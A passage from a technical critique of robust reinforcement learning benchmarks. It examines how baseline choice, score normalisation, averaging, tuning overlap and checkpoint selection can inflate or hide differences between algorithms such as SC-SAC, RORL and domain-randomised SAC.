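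The three algorithms that generate next states all build on IQL, a standard offline algorithm. They beat the standard average by 9.8 points, but IQL alone accounts for 7.3 of those, and the remaining 2.5 could be due to chance.

The standard average is a poor reference for the online algorithms because four of the six algorithms in it learn offline. Suppose robustness had no benefit, and online algorithms scored 60 and offline ones 50. The standard average would be 53.3, so every online robust algorithm would appear to gain 6.7 points. In the same example, the mix of online and offline algorithms would add only about 1 point to the robust group's overall lead.

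*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) also found that the choice of base algorithm can matter more than the robust method. It scores algorithms by their worst performance over a set of physical changes. On two versions of the hopper task, ordinary SAC scored 14 and 5.8, better than earlier robust algorithms, although it did poorly on most other robots. The paper's own robust method, IWOCS, scored 32.7 and 12.7 on the same two versions.

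The first two rows of the table are also relevant to SC-SAC. The three online algorithms with a changed learning rule target misread observations or misleading correlations, not changed physics. They still gained 5.5 points over their base algorithms, close to the 6.6 points gained by the two that train in altered environments. Improvement under changed physics is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has approximated the worst transition law.

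Some of those 5.5 points may come from longer training. Two of the three algorithms, ATLA and ATLA-SA, trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for their base, PPO. ATLA-SA also has a memory of 100 steps, which could help it detect a persistent change.

No algorithm in the library subtracts a penalty on the value function's gradient with respect to the state, so the comparison does not include SC-SAC or anything equivalent. The closest is RORL, an offline algorithm based on SAC that trains its critic and policy to vary little around the states in the dataset. It samples 10 or 20 nearby states instead of using a gradient. Its radii for the critic run from 0.001 to 0.01, similar to those Kuang and colleagues tried, though the units may differ. Chen and colleagues describe RORL as their strongest offline robust algorithm, but they do not compare it with its base algorithm,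 so we can't tell from the table how much of its strength comes from smoothing.

In a separate test on the hopper, SAC with domain randomisation did best under changed dynamics and under delayed actions. (The library calls this method DR-SAC, but it is unrelated to Cui and colleagues' algorithm of the same name.) Its training varied gravity, body shape and motor strength but included no delays. Randomisation can therefore help with a disturbance that was absent from training, so the failure that Kuang and colleagues observed looks less general.

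### How scores can mislead

Averaging over tasks requires a common scale. Chen and colleagues use

100 × (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min),

where R is the average return and R_min and R_max are fixed for each task. One point is worth 33 units of return on the hopper and 124 on the half-cheetah. For the lunar lander, R_min is −213.9, the return of a random policy, and R_max is 136.9, the return of IQL on the unmodified task. If R_max were 250 instead, a lead of 10 points on this task would shrink to 7.6 without any change in how the lander flies. The choice of R_max therefore affects how much each task counts in the average.

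Percentage losses can mislead too. A policy whose score falls from 80 to 60 loses 25%, and one whose score falls from 50 to 40 loses 20%, but the first is still better after the change.

An average can also hide the failures that robust training is meant to prevent. Suppose one policy scores 90 in four conditions and 10 in a fifth, while another scores 70 in all five. The first policy has the higher average, 74 compared with 70, but its worst score is 10. The SC-MDP's objective concerns the worst case, but Kuang and colleagues measure average returns in their graphs and random draws, so their tests do not directly measure what the method is supposed to improve.

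Worst-case scores are harder to measure accurately. The hopper has 24 altered conditions in the online part of the main comparison. If they were all equally hard and each measured score had a random error of 5 points, the lowest of the 24 would on average be almost 10 points too low. Rerunning the policy with new episodes in the lowest-scoring condition would remove this bias.

A good score may also reflect tuning or training on the same changes that appear in the test. Kuang and colleagues chose ε on the hopper, so their other three robots are the fairer test. In RobustRLlib, SAC with domain randomisation was trained on locomotion tasks with gravity, body shape and motor strength between 0.9 and 1.1 times their normal values. The Q1 tests for these tasks use 0.9 and 1.1, so they include no value outside its training range. The stricter levels test larger changes, but in the same three quantities.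 RFQI's score comes from its best checkpoint, while the other algorithms' scores come from their last, which gives RFQI an advantage if its scores fluctuate during training.

A fairer design would choose all settings using one kind of change, such as gravity, and test on another, such as friction. It would also give every method the same number of training steps and tuning attempts.

Even a carefully measured return can leave out safety violations. Chen and colleagues trained a simulated Franka robot arm to open a drawer under altered friction, mass, damping and delays. PPO with domain randomisation succeeded in 99.6% of episodes, as did SPiDR-PPO, an algorithm that also penalises unsafe outcomes. SPiDR-PPO kept the strain on the arm's joint limits within the permitted level in 84% of episodes, while PPO with domain randomisation exceeded that level in every episode.
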